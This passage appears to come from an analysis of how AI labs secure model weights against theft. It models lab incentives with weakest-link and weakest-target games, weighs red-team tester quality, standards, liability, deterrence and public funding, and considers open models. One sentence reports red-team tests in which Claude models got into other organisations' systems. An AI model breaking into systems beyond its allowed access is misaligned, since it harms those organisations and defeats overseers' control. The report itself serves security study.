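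The better the testers are, the more their failure to find a way in should reassure a board. Suppose the board thinks there is a 50% chance that a usable route exists. If the testers would find such a route 60% of the time, their failure lowers the chance to 0.2 ÷ 0.7 = 29%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls to 0.4 ÷ 0.9 = 44%. The lab can estimate the testers' ability by planting weaknesses for them to find, including a few that involve people and suppliers. It should also test each layer separately, as RAND recommends, because one strong layer can hide the failure of another.

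The choice of tester matters too. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and two of those three co-founded it. The paper discloses these ties, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Irregular also ran the tests in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The recommendation may still be right, but neither the testers nor the security team they are testing should decide which routes to leave out of the tests.

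### The least protected lab

A thief who wants a capability, and doesn't care whose model provides it, can go to whichever lab is easiest to rob. If three labs have equally useful models, two of them may have spent far more on security than the third without making the capability any harder to steal.

Varian's weakest-link result explains how this can happen even when every lab acts sensibly in its own interest. The earlier version gave everyone the same stake, but labs' stakes differ. Suppose lab i loses vᵢ if the capability leaks and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, and let P(x) be the chance that the capability stays secret when the least careful lab makes effort x. Lab i then stops when

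vᵢP′(x) = cᵢ, or P′(x) = cᵢ ÷ vᵢ.

The first lab to stop is therefore the one with the highest ratio of cost to stake, which is not necessarily the one with the highest cost, and the others stop when it does.

For example, let P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), and let a unit of effort cost every lab $100 million. Then P′(x) equals the chance of a leak, so each lab stops adding effort when that chance has fallen to cᵢ ÷ vᵢ.

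| Lab | Loss if the capability leaks | Chance of a leak at which the lab stops |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 billion | 1% |
| B | $2 billion | 5% |
| C | $500 million | 20% |

All three labs settle at a 20% chance of a leak and spend $161 million each. Someone who owned all three would compare the combined stake of $12.5 billion with the $300 million it costs to raise every lab's effort by one unit, and would cut the chance of a leak to 2.4% by spending $373 million per lab. If a leak also did $100 billion of harm to the public, the best chance of a leak for the labs and the public together would be 0.27%, at $593 million per lab.

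Lab A could pay lab C to improve its security. Cutting C's chance of a leak from 20% to 2.4% would leave C about $124 million worse off and A about $1.5 billion better off, so a payment could leave both labs better off. But A would be handing money to a competitor and might not be able to tell whether C had spent it on security. Sharing tools and warnings is easier. If A's help cut C's cost from $100 million to $25 million per unit, C would keep investing in security until its chance of a leak fell to 5%.

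The example slightly understates the risk, because a determined thief can try each lab in turn. If the three labs had independent leak chances of 1%, 5% and 20%, the chance that at least one leaked would be about 25%. But models are not fully interchangeable. When one lab is clearly ahead, a thief can't steal its newest capability from the others, so only that lab's own protection matters.

### Being harder to rob than a rival

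A lab's managers may care more about whether the capability leaks from their own lab than about whether it leaks at all. *Secure or Insure?*, by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, describes this situation as a weakest-target game, in which the attacker robs only the least protected player and everyone else is unharmed. The game fits a spammer who wants control of some computers and doesn't mind whose they are.

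No fixed set of choices is stable in this game. If all players have the same protection, any one of them can escape attack by adding slightly more. The others then do the same, until protection costs more than it saves. At that point one player does better by giving up protection, and the others can cut back to just above that player's level.

The stable outcome is for everyone to be unpredictable. Let N be the number of players, p the probability of an attack, L the loss and b the cost of a unit of protection. If insurance is too expensive to be worth buying, each player picks a protection level at random, in such a way that the chance of its exceeding e is

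(1 − be ÷ pL)^(1 ÷ (N − 1)).

A player at level e is the victim only if all N − 1 rivals are better protected, which has probability 1 − be ÷ pL. The expected loss is therefore pL − be. Adding the cost of protection, be, gives an expected total cost of pL at every level, so no player gains by choosing a different level.

With five labs, an expected loss pL of $100 million, and complete protection costing at least that much, each lab spends $80 million on average and expects to lose another $20 million to theft. Their costs total $500 million. A central planner could leave one lab unprotected and give the others a token amount of protection, which would cut the total to about $100 million. Grossklags and colleagues suggest that the planner could use a decoy computer as the unprotected target.

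The planner's solution would be terrible for model weights, because the thief would get the capability from the sacrificed lab. The random outcome isn't much better. The five labs together spend $400 million on protection, but the least protected one spends only about $44 million on average. The rest of the money mostly diverts the thief to another lab. A decoy could still help if it held fake weights. RAND includes such decoys at SL3 to raise the alarm, but notes that many experts think they don't work.

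Grossklags and colleagues also let players insure themselves, which means reducing their own loss from an attack instead of preventing it, for example by keeping backups. In the weakest-link game, this option can lead players to stop protecting. Suppose the expected loss is $100 million, full protection costs $60 million and full insurance costs $80 million. If the least protected player has less than half of full protection, the others do better to insure themselves and stop protecting. This becomes more likely as the number of players grows. If each of five players has a 5% chance of falling below half, there is a 23% chance that at least one does.

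A backup can't make a stolen model secret again. The nearest substitute may be to release a better model before the thief can profit from the old one. This protects the lab's sales but not the people the thief harms, and it gives a lab that doubts its rivals' security another reason to hurry.

### Who pays for the public's share

Competition on speed makes the problem worse, because a lab that accepts slower research falls behind if its competitors don't do the same. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risks relative to their competitors, which could let them relax their standards together.

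A compulsory minimum standard addresses both problems, because it improves protection at the least protected lab and slows all labs at once. In the three-lab example, a rule that forced C to cut its chance of a leak to 5% would also lead A and B to do more, since their extra effort would no longer be wasted. Several groups are doing work that could support such a standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends insider-threat programmes to its members in its *Issue Brief*. In July, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held a workshop that included talks on an SL3 standard from RAND and on the SL5 standard. Later that month, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft analysis of threats and gaps for the agency.

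Existing standards for data centres do not protect well enough against states. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, by the American think tank FAI, points out that they rarely require strong controls on the signals that equipment gives off, except at classified sites. Monitoring designed for office networks may also not cope with the volume of data in AI systems.

One objection to a detailed standard is that it encourages staff to complete a checklist instead of looking for their own weak points. RAND acknowledges this risk, but warns that a company can meet a very flexible standard and still be insecure. A standard also binds only the labs under its jurisdiction. If the least protected lab is abroad, the standard slows the other labs down, and attackers can still use the easiest way in.

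Liability would make a lab pay for the harm that follows a theft. If lab C had to cover the full $100 billion, it would reduce the chance of a leak to 0.1%. But it may not have that much, and if it could pay at most $5 billion, it would reduce the chance only to 1.8%. If, with that same limit, only one theft in 50 became public, the expected bill for a theft would drop to $100 million and C would accept a chance of about 17%, close to the 20% it chose with no liability at all. A $1 million fine for the theft would have almost no effect. Liability also gives a lab a reason to keep a theft quiet. Inspectors who can penalise missing protections before any theft avoid these problems, though they need a standard to inspect against.

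Governments could punish the thief instead. In *Blue versus Red*, Fultz and Grossklags extend the same family of games to include an attacker who may face a penalty. The attacker stays away if the probability of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the value of what it would steal. To deter a state that values a model at $10 billion and has a 10% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed $100 billion, which few sanctions are likely to reach. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted nevertheless ranked a national deterrence strategy as the top priority. Better detection would help, because doubling the chance of exposure halves the penalty needed.

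Public money is the most direct way to pay for protection that benefits the public. Gekker and colleagues suggest joint investment in measures that no company could justify commercially, along with classified threat warnings and help with vetting staff. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5, the highest level. RAND expects that SL5 would require help from national security agencies.

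Taxpayers may object to subsidising some of the world's richest companies, especially if the companies would have bought the protection anyway. A government could make companies pay for a compulsory minimum and help only with measures beyond it. Giving officials access to a lab also adds people whom an attacker could recruit. Governments have also been victims of theft. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the victims of severe breaches. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the speaker says China obtained many of the plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure companies on the project and using their access to reach others, even though the US government had strong reasons to protect the aircraft.

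### Open models a few months behind

Once a developer releases a model's weights to the public, there is no point in guarding the remaining copies. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, most of the known frontier Chinese models are open in this way. Anyone can get the capabilities these models have, however well other labs guard their own models. A lab with a better model is therefore protecting only the capabilities that open models lack.

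Suppose open models catch up after six months. A thief who takes the weights on the first day gains six months, and one who needs four months to get in gains two. Delaying the thief until the open model appears is as good as preventing the theft, at least for that capability. If the lead shrank to two months, a first-day theft would be worth about a third as much, and a lab would have less reason to accept strict rules that slow its research.

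However, each new model renews the lead. A state that could steal every model as soon as it was ready would stay at the frontier instead of six months behind. Those months can matter a great deal for hacking, because defenders can use the newest model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. Weak security may also shorten the lead, if developers of open models catch up partly through stolen know-how or distillation.

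A lab can reasonably relax an old model's protection and spend the savings on protecting its newest model once open models match the old one in every dangerous ability, not just in average test scores.
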